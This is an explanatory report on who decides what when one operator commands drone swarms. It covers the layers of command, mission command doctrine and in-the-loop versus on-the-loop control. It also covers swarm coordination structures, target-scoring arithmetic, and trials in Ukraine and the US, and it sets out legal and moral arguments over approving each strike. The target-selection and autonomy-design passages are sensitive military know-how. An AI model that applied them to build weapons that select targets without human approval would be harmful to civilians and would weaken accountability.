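# Human judgment in the command of drone swarms and automated military logistics

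## Who decides what between a commander's order and a single drone

Most armed drones have flown one at a time, each with its own crew on the ground. Armed forces now want one person to direct dozens of them at once. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another without a person steering each one. An orchestrator is the software that turns a person's order into tasks and assigns them to the drones. In supply, an orchestrator matches what a unit needs with what a depot holds and sends a vehicle. In both cases, a single order leads to a long series of smaller decisions, and people make only some of them.

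In January 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit offered companies up to 100 million dollars for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into commands that machines carry out, according to *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The Pentagon wants any service member to be able to give such orders in plain English, without a specially trained pilot for each drone or robot boat, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced that it had advanced the programme, as Newsroom America reported in *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department will publish the results when the challenge ends.

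### Six layers

A layer is a level at which someone or something makes decisions. Six layers lie between a government and a single drone. They are roles, and one person can fill two. In a small unit, for example, the commander may also operate the screen.

Political and legal authority comes first. Governments decide what an operation is for, and military authorities turn their conditions into rules of engagement. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) gives the official American definition of these rules as directives on the circumstances and limitations under which US forces start or continue combat with other forces. A typical decision at this layer puts a kind of target or a place off limits, such as everything across a border. According to the textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement*, the rules never restrict self-defence or prescribe how to carry out a mission. Junior officers seldom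 see the full rules.

The operational headquarters runs a campaign, mainly by allocating resources and setting constraints. It typically decides which battalion gets the drones and when the airspace is free. Under the U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019), commanders also identify the decisions that only they may make. A headquarters could use that power to reserve for itself the decision on every attack near a town, regardless of what the software at lower levels could do.

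The tactical commander comes next. This officer holds authority and legal responsibility for the mission, and typically decides whether to launch and within what limits. Before launch, the limits are set on area, time, type of target and number of attacks.

The operator uses the orchestrator's interface during the mission, and might send six drones from an empty valley to look at a road where something has moved. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants people to give such orders the way they already command. In the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, he describes people stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

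The orchestrator then assigns each drone a task. It might give the north-eastern corner to the drone that is closest and has the most charge left. A similar system in logistics might decide which of two companies gets the last crate of batteries.

The software on board each drone makes the lowest-level decisions, typically ones like climbing a few metres because a neighbour has come too close. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force captain, compares this with a pilot in formation, who needs no order to avoid hitting the lead aircraft. Enloe would leave navigation, spacing and collision avoidance to the individual drone, so that the swarm keeps working when its link to the ground fails.

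Decisions become smaller and more frequent from the commander down to the single drone. Rules of engagement can stand for months, while on-board software corrects a drone's course many times a second. The choice of a target has no fixed level, because a commander can make it before launch, an operator on a screen, or software in flight. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes this as the most commonly cited definition.

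### Command, control and mission command

Armies distinguished the authority to command from the regulation of forces long before software could do any of the regulating. Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority by a designated commander over the forces assigned to a mission, and the term also covers the people and systems through which the commander works. Command is the authority itself, which a person holds lawfully through rank or appointment. The U.S. Army holds that only an individual can command, not an organisation or a headquarters. Control is the regulation of forces so that they carry out the commander's intent. Much of it is collecting, processing and passing on information, and the U.S. Army considers it more science than art. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues summarise it, differs slightly. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability,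 and the commander's two functions are to decide and to lead. Control is a narrower authority over part of what other units do.

Control is easy to share with an orchestrator, since dividing a search area among drones is the sort of work a staff has always done for its commander. Command is harder to share with a machine, because a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. A lieutenant given authority must account to the commander for how it was used. Nobody can hold a program to account in that way, so responsibility for what it does must rest with the officer who launched the mission, and perhaps also with those who built and approved the software.

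Mission command is a doctrine for delegating authority in which superiors state the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates choose how to do it. It came from Prussia, where it became known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The U.S. Army traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory over Prussia at Jena in 1806. The Australian Army Journal's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, which draws on specialist German studies, gives a later and more convincing origin. In that account, the early reforms were only a starting point, and the decisive step was an order of 16 December 1858 in which Prince William, the new regent, told his generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors. Officers known as "normal-tacticians" long argued against the principle, doubting that an army could decentralise anything as complex as a modern infantry attack. The army adopted the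 principle in its field manual of 1888, but the arguments continued into the next century.

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, argued that commanders should delegate because one who keeps intervening takes over work that belongs to others until he has more than he can do. One person trying to steer forty drones would have the same problem.

This freedom was always limited by the duty to obey a superior's intent, though some officers ignored that limit. By the Second World War, some higher-level officers pursued their own plans on the pretext that they had orders "to destroy the enemy". Between the wars, some German officers had also argued that radio reduced the need for independence. The historian Marco Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found relatively little mission command at the tactical level, which he attributed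 partly to improved communications. A reliable link to every drone would likewise let a superior make decisions that Moltke had to leave to others, provided that the superior could keep up with them.

The U.S. Army now lists seven principles of mission command. Competence is one, and the other six are these:

- Mutual trust is the confidence of commanders and subordinates that they can rely on one another, which they build through shared experience.
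- Shared understanding means that they see the situation and the purpose of the operation in the same way.
- Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.
- Mission orders state the result to achieve and leave the means to the subordinate.
- Disciplined initiative is a duty to act within the intent when the plan no longer fits the situation.
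- Accepted risk means that commanders weigh a danger and take it knowingly, because waiting for certainty has dangers of its own.

Hepworth and colleagues compared the mission command principles of NATO and five armies. The American, Australian and Canadian armies list all six principles, New Zealand's lists only intent, and NATO lists trust and shared understanding. Practice varies as well. Before the current American manual came out, General Townsend, who headed the army's training and doctrine command, conceded in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". So an army that proposes to treat drones as subordinates under mission command would be using a model that it applies unevenly to people, apart from the dispute over whether a machine can follow intent.

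U.S. Army doctrine tells commanders to adjust the level of control to the situation, considering factors including risk, training, the rules of engagement and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity. For example, the landing phase of an air assault needs precise synchronisation, while the ground manoeuvre that follows needs less detail.

### In the loop and on the loop

Under the same manual, subordinates should, as far as they can, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. In the later debate about machines, a commander who supervises a machine on those terms is "on the loop", meaning that the machine acts unless a person stops it. A commander is "in the loop" when the machine waits for a person's approval.

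In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a person in the loop as someone without whose contribution the process cannot produce a decision. A person on the loop can prevent or change a decision that the process otherwise produces by default. An operator is therefore on the loop if an attack goes ahead when he or she does nothing, however closely he or she has been watching. The operator is in the loop if the attack waits for approval, even if that approval has become routine. By this test, a system that gives a person ten seconds to veto an attack keeps that person on the loop, even if its makers call the veto a form of approval.

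Baum and Laux also distinguish kinds of on-the-loop control by their timing. A person can watch in real time and intervene at once, read the logs afterwards and change how the system behaves on later occasions, or set constraints beforehand on what the system may do. They call the last kind anticipatory. Limits on a drone mission are of this kind, and the commander who sets them shapes every later attack without being present.

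One mission can combine these arrangements because each label describes a person's place in a particular decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm every lane change but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, though someone may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity in advance. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) applies the distinction to swarms. In a search and rescue mission, the operator may have to identify a victim's exact position on a camera feed, which puts them in the loop for that step, while only supervising other functions. Asking whether a drone mission has "a human in the loop" therefore requires specifying which decision is meant.

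### Forty drones and one operator

In a hypothetical mission, a battalion commander sends 40 drones under one operator to find and attack rocket launchers in a 10 km by 10 km area for four hours, while software manages battery resupply. With all 40 drones in the air, each would have 2.5 square kilometres to search, and more when some are on the ground for a fresh battery.

A person or a machine must make at least the following decisions. The last column lists the layers that could make each one, whether or not they should.

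| Decision | When it arises | Who or what could take it |
|---|---|---|
| May the force attack rocket launchers in this area at all? | Days or weeks before | Political and legal authority |
| Does this battalion get the drones and the airspace? | Hours or days before | Operational headquarters |
| Does the mission launch, and within what limits? | Shortly before launch | Commander |
| Which drone searches which part of the box? | At launch, and after every loss | Operator or orchestrator |
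| How does a drone keep clear of its neighbours? | Continuously | On-board software |
| Is this object a launcher or an ordinary lorry? | At every sighting | Operator, orchestrator or on-board software |
| Are civilians close by, and is the expected harm to them acceptable? | Before every attack | Commander or operator; for software, in dispute |
| Does a drone attack now, and which one? | At every confirmed target | Commander, operator, orchestrator or on-board software |
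| Does a second drone attack if the first one misses? | Seconds or minutes later | Operator, orchestrator or on-board software |
| May a drone follow a launcher that drives out of the box? | Without warning | Commander in advance, or operator in the moment |
| What does a drone do when its link fails? | Without warning | Commander in advance, or on-board software in the moment |
| Which drones come back for batteries, and when? | Throughout the four hours | Operator or orchestrator |
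| Who gets the last batteries if another battalion wants them too? | When stocks run low | Operational headquarters or supply software |
| Does the mission end early? | At any time | Commander or operator |

Hardly anyone would give the first three decisions to software, and no person could manually keep 40 drones from colliding. People disagree about the decisions in the rows between, which affect one another. For example, a decision about batteries can affect a decision about force. If the orchestrator recalls a drone that is watching a suspected launcher to give it a new battery, the operator loses the picture needed to judge an attack.

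There are four competing views on which decisions in this list a person must take, and when. The first requires a person to approve every attack. Under the second, commanders set intent and limits and leave the rest to machines. The third spreads human judgment over the design, authorisation and use of a weapon. According to the fourth, speed and jamming rule out human involvement at the last step.

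## How swarm software turns one order into many actions

All four views depend on what an operator can see and change while the drones are working. An orchestrator takes an order through eight steps: intent, plan, division into tasks, assignment, movement, detection, attack and report. The battalion's mission with 40 drones can illustrate these steps, though products differ in the details.

### From the order to the report

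The operator first states an intent, such as finding the rocket launchers in the box while staying north of a river. The Pentagon's guidance for companies, as Breaking Defense reported, includes a sample order to hold position, save battery and wait for another task "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software must turn "threat" into something a sensor can detect. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* quotes another official example: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". For this order, the software must also work out which vessel the operator means. If the screen repeats the order in exact terms, with the vessel marked on a map, the operator can correct a misunderstanding before anything moves.

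The orchestrator then drafts a plan with routes, times and a search pattern. The operator would see it on a map and could edit or reject it. A plan for 40 drones contains more detail than anyone is likely to read under pressure, so in practice the operator would approve a summary.

The next step is to divide the order into tasks. In a simple division, ten groups of four drones would each search 10 square kilometres. In *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms* (2012), Beal, a researcher at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, gave this step to people. The paper used infantry as its model because an officer can give one order to a company, a platoon or a squad. The "officers" would split the swarm into units on a map and could hand some units to other officers. If software proposes the split instead, the operator can redraw the boundaries that look wrong.

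Each task then needs a particular drone. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, Serhii Kupriienko, founder of the Ukrainian company Swarmer, describes drones that exchange targets among themselves and choose a suitable payload for each. An operator might see these assignments as lines on the map and change one. Changing 40 by hand would take about as long as giving 40 separate orders, so an operator who dislikes the general pattern has to change the priorities that produced it.

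To move the swarm, Beal treats it as a continuous substance spread over the ground. A command gives a direction and speed for every point in it (a vector field), and each drone follows the ones for its own position. Other software adjusts this movement to prevent collisions and takes over any drone that needs fuel or repairs. The operator can therefore make a unit spread out, move or form a line without knowing which drones are in it. Safety and supply take precedence over the order, so a careless order may waste time but should not cause crashes.

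The operator sees a simplified version of all this. Beal proposes showing the readings of many drones as one continuous map, reducing a unit to a figure such as its average fuel, or letting the operator look through the camera nearest to a chosen point. Such displays can hide problems, since a unit with an average charge of 60 per cent may include four drones that are about to land. The display can also be out of date, and the Pentagon's guidance requires it to show realistically how good the communications are and what the drones are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Otherwise, an operator might keep giving orders to a drone that stopped receiving them ten minutes earlier.

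When a drone's camera picks up something that looks like a launcher, recognition software labels it. With a good link, the operator can look at the picture, reject the label or send another drone for a second angle. But links that carry high-definition video can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, by Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Other drones can relay the picture, but if none is in the right place, the operator may receive only a label and a position.

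A setting that someone chose before launch determines whether the operator must approve each attack ("in the loop"), can monitor and stop it ("on the loop"), or learns of it only afterwards. Even if each attack needs approval, software can still choose which drone to use, how it approaches and when it releases its weapon.

After an attack, a drone sends back pictures of the damage, and the operator can order a second attack or declare the target destroyed. If software makes that judgment and wrongly declares the target destroyed, the orchestrator will release the drones that were waiting to attack again. The orchestrator also repeats the assignment step after every loss, sighting or low battery. Two hours into the mission, the swarm may be following a plan quite different from the one the operator approved.

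### Four control structures

How much of this a person can inspect depends partly on where the planning happens. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four structures, from most to least centralised. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute.

| Structure | How the drones coordinate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
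|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One planner collects their data and gives each drone a task | Finds a good solution quickly | Needs high bandwidth, and detailed plans can fail when the situation changes |
| Hierarchical | Squad-level controllers direct the drones, and higher controllers direct the squads | Moves decisions closer to the fighting while keeping an overall plan | Still needs bandwidth between the levels |
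| By consensus | The drones vote or hold an auction | Works with low bandwidth | May need several rounds to find the best solution |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to its neighbours or surroundings, as birds and termites do | Works without direct communication, which makes it immune to direct jamming | Specific actions are hard to predict |

Centralised control leaves the most decisions to a person. The whole plan is in one place, so an operator can read it, change an assignment or stop an attack before the instruction goes out. But this takes time, and the drones must be able to communicate with the planner.

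Under hierarchical control, a person can take the place of any controller in the chain. An operator might send one squad of drones to the east side of the search area and let the squad's software choose the search pattern. Scharre cites research on strategy games in which some programs ran squads, others moved several squads at once, and others decided when to attack. In a swarm, people could make the strategic decisions and leave lower-level ones to machines.

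When drones coordinate by consensus, they have no finished plan until their vote or auction ends. A person decides beforehand what the drones may bid for and what each target is worth. An operator with a link to the swarm could also approve or reject the result, but the drones would have to wait for the answer.

Under emergent coordination, a person mainly sets the rules by which each drone reacts and chooses where and when to release the swarm. Operators could still influence the swarm in flight. Scharre suggests using simulated "pheromones", like the scents that insects leave, to attract drones to targets and repel them from threats. But there is no plan listing the attacks for an operator to review.

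Scharre illustrates how effective decentralised forces can be with the Allied paratroopers scattered over Normandy on D-Day. The drop wrecked detailed plans, but it left small groups that the Germans found nearly impossible to counter. Scharre's example of guidance simple enough for such groups is to run towards gunfire and "shoot anyone not dressed like you". The comparison works less well for drones, because a drone would need software to exempt a farmer from that rule, whereas a paratrooper would know not to apply it.

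Scharre thinks the best swarm would change its structure during a mission, using bandwidth when it is available and deciding locally when it is not. If the swarm switched to local decisions, an operator who had been approving attacks from a central plan would lose both the plan and the means to approve anything. A commander who allows this switch therefore has to decide before launch whether the swarm may keep attacking after it.

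If the work becomes too much for one person, Scharre would divide it. One controller could watch the condition of the drones, another set the goals, and another approve the use of force. The controller approving force could look closely at each attack, but would depend on the others to know what the rest of the swarm was doing.

### Libraries of plays

Designers can give swarm software a library of rehearsed manoeuvres, or plays, so that it does not have to invent tactics during a mission.

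*Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018) describes a system, known as MASC, for turning one order into many drone actions. Giles, a US Navy commander writing a doctoral dissertation, started with the mission and divided it into phases, then tactics, then plays, then algorithms. Most earlier designers had started with the behaviour of single drones and worked upwards. A mission to intercept smugglers at sea, for example, has phases for preparing the drones, flying out, working on station, returning and recovering the drones. On station, the swarm might use a search tactic. In one play within that tactic, the drones could sweep an area in parallel lines, with an algorithm working out the spacing.

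Giles's library has 16 tactics, including efficient search, evasive search, tracking, relaying communications, attacking and assessing the damage. Giles applied the system to a battle between two swarms, the interception of smugglers and disaster relief, and concluded that it improved on earlier methods by building in military doctrine, making designs easier to reuse and swarms more accessible to users. This was the designer's own assessment, though it drew partly on an exercise with two groups of participants.

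An armed force can also test a play before using it in combat. Giles modelled the missions in Monterey Phoenix, a tool that generates possible sequences of events. In the battle between swarms, one sequence contained potentially undesired behaviour. Finding such a sequence on a computer is much cheaper than finding it in flight, but the model covers only the events its designer included.

The person who writes a play makes some of the operator's decisions in advance. An attack play might send two drones at each target, so that the second can strike if the first misses. An operator who selects "attack" also authorises that second strike, perhaps without thinking about it.

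The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research in the United States, pursued the same idea on a larger scale. Its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET) ran from 2017 to 2021. Its manager, Timothy Chung, was one of the people who approved Giles's dissertation. OFFSET aimed to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 drones and ground robots in a city, where buildings block sight and radio signals. Two contractors built complete swarm systems, and DARPA invited universities and smaller companies to add tactics and other components in short rounds of work. DARPA tested the results in simulation and in field trials, which also produced data on operators' workload. In the field, an operator could use a virtual-reality display to choose a tactic and where to apply it, and the software then selected suitable robots and carried out the tactic.

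### Choosing a target by score

A play sets out how to attack, but the software still needs a way to choose between targets. A simple method gives each target a score:

score = value × chance of success

Suppose a launcher is worth 10 and a drone has a 0.5 chance of destroying it, while a radar is worth 6 and the drone has a 0.9 chance of destroying it. Multiplying value by chance gives the launcher a score of 5.0 and the radar 5.4, so the drone goes for the radar. If someone raises the launcher's value above 10.8, its score exceeds 5.4 and the drone switches to the launcher.

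The person who set the value therefore chose between the launcher and the radar, perhaps weeks earlier and without seeing either. An operator who watches the drone turn towards the radar sees only the result of that choice. Scharre counts changing a swarm's goals or its members' preferences as a form of human control, and setting these values is how that control might work in practice. To use it well, an operator would need to see the values and know who set them.

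The chance of success also affects the choice of target, and software may estimate it during the flight. If haze lowers the drone's chance against the radar from 0.9 to 0.8, the radar's score falls to 4.8 and the drone goes for the launcher instead, though nobody has changed a value. The person who sets the values decides how much each target matters, but conditions on the day can still change which one the drone chooses.

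With several drones, the best choice for the group can differ from the best choice for each drone. Suppose that a second drone has a chance of 0.2 against the launcher and 0.8 against the radar:

| | Launcher (value 10) | Radar (value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| First drone | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 |
| Second drone | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 |

If the first drone takes the radar and the second takes the launcher, the total is 7.4. If they swap, the total is 9.8. A central planner that compares both arrangements will find the better one, but a simple auction that accepts the highest bid first will assign the radar to the first drone, whose bid of 5.4 is the highest. Better auctions can avoid this, usually by exchanging more messages. An operator who knows only that the first drone scores higher against the radar might think the better arrangement is a mistake and overrule it.

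The same arithmetic applies to protecting civilians. Designers could subtract 3 points from the score of a launcher near a house. With the launcher's value at 11, its score would fall from 5.5 to 2.5, and the drone would choose the radar. But if someone later raised the launcher's value to 20, it would score 7 after the deduction and the drone would attack it. Because a high enough value can outweigh any deduction, a commander who wants to forbid something should set a limit instead. A limit that excludes every target near a house would hold whatever the values were.

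In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software of this kind can be a weapon system in its own right. They would extend the American definition of an autonomous weapon system to any program that meets it, even one running on a computer far from the drones. This makes sense in the scoring example, where the drone that hits the radar may have had no part in choosing it.

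### Swarmer and Delta in Ukraine

Swarmer's software is the best-known case of swarm coordination in combat. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025. A Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight at once, tests had involved up to 25, and the company was preparing to test 100. Units had first used the technology about a year earlier, to lay mines.

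In the attacks Cherevko describes, one drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The others are large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench, and they time the releases themselves. The crew is three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator), where a conventional operation would need nine.

At one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. This problem can grow quickly with swarm size. If every drone communicates with every other, three drones have 3 connections, eight have 28, and 25 have 300. A swarm of 100 would have 4,950, which is a strong reason to divide it into squads or limit what the drones share.

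According to Cherevko, Kupriienko said that the operator sets a search area and "commands the drones to attack once the target is located". This could mean that the operator waits until the drones find a target and then orders the attack, which would put the operator in the loop. It could also mean that the operator gives a standing order at the start to attack whatever the drones find. The standing order fits the rest of the description better, since the drones "then take over" and one of them identifies the target. In that case, the human chooses an area and a kind of target, and the software applies that choice to a particular trench.

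Kupriienko also told Defense One that Ukrainians at the front had carried out more than 70,000 operations with Swarmer's software, with pilots supervising. Tollast, writing later for RUSI, judges that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Both statements can be true, because the company's figure does not separate coordinated attacks from other uses of the software, and Tollast uses "swarm" to mean a group of collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations on their own. He describes current technology as one operator controlling several machines. A hundred missions with three drones each would also be a tiny part of a war in which, according to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. Tollast's judgment therefore describes the war as a whole better, though some units appear to use Swarmer's software routinely.

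Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, is far more widespread, but of the eight steps it mainly supports planning, detection and reporting. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them, and its developers added functions as the war required them. As Bondar and Mande describe it, Delta now combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports. It also helps units keep their drones out of one another's way and tell friend from foe, and it streams live video with AI analysis. People still fly most of the drones, and a single strike by a small attack drone can take three to six people. Bondar and Mande write that in a typical strike these include "a commander making the engagement call". They expect such software eventually to make decisions at every stage from detection to attack.

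### The Orchestrator challenge and other American trials

Earlier American trials with groups of robots were fairly simple. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* cites the Navy's SWARM event, in which about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and its LOCUST event, in which the manoeuvres were choreographed. The Orchestrator challenge is harder because the software must direct air, ground and sea vehicles from different makers, adapt the plan when conditions change, and work when the connection to the operator comes and goes.

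The Defense Innovation Unit planned five phases over six months, and only companies that completed one phase could enter the next. The later phases include finding and attacking targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI, which have since merged, were reportedly working on the whole project. OpenAI took a narrower part through two defence companies. Unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in flying the swarm or choosing targets. Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's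 *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

Several defence officials wanted the same restriction for generative AI in general, so that it would translate commands but not control the drones' behaviour. This would rule out using language models as planners. A model that only translates can still translate an order wrongly, but if it has to choose from a library of tested plays, even a wrong choice is a manoeuvre that someone has examined.

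The challenge has no announced winner, although the original timetable suggested it would finish in the summer of 2026. Officials have also not made clear who would approve a strike. In the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement at the start of the challenge, General Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. In November, Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who works on the Pentagon's unmanned systems, said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", Newsroom America reported. Either description could apply to an operator who approves every attack or to one who only supervises.

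On 8 January 2026, in a smaller American experiment called Swarm Forge, a leading drone and three expendable followers struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit", which would lead a viewer to conclude that the drone chose the targets. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Both accounts could be true if the operator chose the tanks beforehand and the leading drone then recognised them.

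The American company Shield AI says the Pentagon has also selected its Hivemind software for LUCAS drones. LUCAS is a cheap one-way attack drone that the US military copied from an Iranian design and first used in combat against Iran in 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* quotes the company as saying that the drones will "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". One operator would still "command a swarm of autonomous systems operating together". Both statements can be true if the operator assigns the mission and the software carries it out, but they leave open who approves a strike.

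Hivemind has done related work on other aircraft. In a test in Oklahoma, it reassigned targets between drones in flight without human intervention, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a third-hand Ukrainian report. The operators had loaded only a general mission plan before launch, and a larger drone relayed new tasks and coordinates to fast attack drones. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that in November Hivemind flew uncrewed combat aircraft in formation and through tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI had planned to demonstrate the LUCAS swarm in autumn 2026, but as of early December there appears to be no public report that it did so.

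## The view that a person must approve every attack

American officials and companies have left open who approves a strike by a swarm. Under the first of the four views, a person must approve each strike. A drone may search, recognise and aim by itself, but it attacks only after someone has looked at the particular target and agreed. People defend this rule on legal, moral and practical grounds. Most of its defenders make exceptions, and several leading supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would accept limits instead of approval for some targets.

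### The legal argument

International humanitarian law governs how the parties to a conflict fight, and three of its principles apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would violate either of the other two principles. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three. The United States has not joined that treaty but accepts the principles.

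Applying them depends on facts that can change within minutes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. An army uses a civilian bus to move soldiers, and the bus goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. Whoever approved the attack while the soldiers were on board made a lawful decision, but it is wrong by the time of the strike.

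Proportionality is harder still, because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, and the advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a town brings more advantage than destroying one with no rockets left, though the two might look the same on camera. Attacks on people are also difficult because nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and recognising surrender can mean reading a gesture. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

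But the law does not specify when a person must make the judgment. It places duties on people, and a commander who has good reason to think that an area will stay empty of civilians for an hour could carry out those duties before launch. Russia uses a broader version of this point to oppose new rules. According to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that existing law applies fully and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The legal case for requiring a person to approve each attack is therefore strongest where the facts are likely to change between the decision and the strike, and weaker for a target such as a warship far out at sea.

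### The moral argument

The moral argument would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. If software picks out a soldier and kills him, nobody has decided that this man should die. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

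In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025), a professor of international law, objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. Shany's reason is that people can act in ways those rules do not demand. For instance, a soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that there should be limits on how far anyone turns killing into a system, because people have applied violence systematically before, including in colonial wars and genocides.

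Heller (2023) replies that critics of these weapons imagine an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately and reasons well. Real soldiers are often tired, frightened or misinformed. This is a good answer to the claim that people make fewer errors than machines, but it is weaker against Shany, who grants that machines might make fewer. Shany's argument has a different weakness, which is that requiring approval protects nobody unless the person approving is able and willing to refuse, and people tend to accept what a machine recommends. The argument also applies mainly to killing people. It hardly applies to an attack on an unattended radar, but it usually applies to an attack on a rocket launcher, which tends to have a crew.

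### A platoon leader's mistake

The practical argument is that ground combat is too confusing for software to judge. Ramos (2026) makes this argument from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and was twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

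Ramos thinks that software might have helped by combining the reports and pointing out contradictions, but that a person should still make the decision, because "AI computes; it does not judge". A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers use behaviour and context to interpret such a scene, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

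The story supports the argument for accountability, since everyone knew straight away whose decision the attack was. It also seems to support the other side, because an experienced leader with every advantage approved the attack and the approval did not prevent the mistake. This suggests that approval may do little to prevent a mistake when all the information points the same way. Ramos got it wrong with three sources, and the operator of 40 drones may have only a label and a blurred picture.

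Ramos does not apply the rule everywhere. He writes that autonomous weapons "may work" at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where little can confuse a sensor. The battalion's search area is harder for a sensor than these settings but easier than a city street. A launcher is fairly easy to recognise in an empty valley but not when parked among lorries in a farmyard.

### What supporters of a treaty ask for

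The ICRC does not ask for a person to approve every attack. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot predict and those that target people directly. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

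The working paper of August 2026 proposes a clause that would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. Another clause would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. These are military however they are used, whereas the bus becomes a target only through its use. A rocket launcher would count as military by nature, so under the ICRC's rules the battalion's drones could attack launchers without approval if the commander had set suitable limits, but they could not attack the crew running from one.

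Human Rights Watch has long wanted a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or target people, and that requires people to keep control of all others. Shortly before the autumn conference, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

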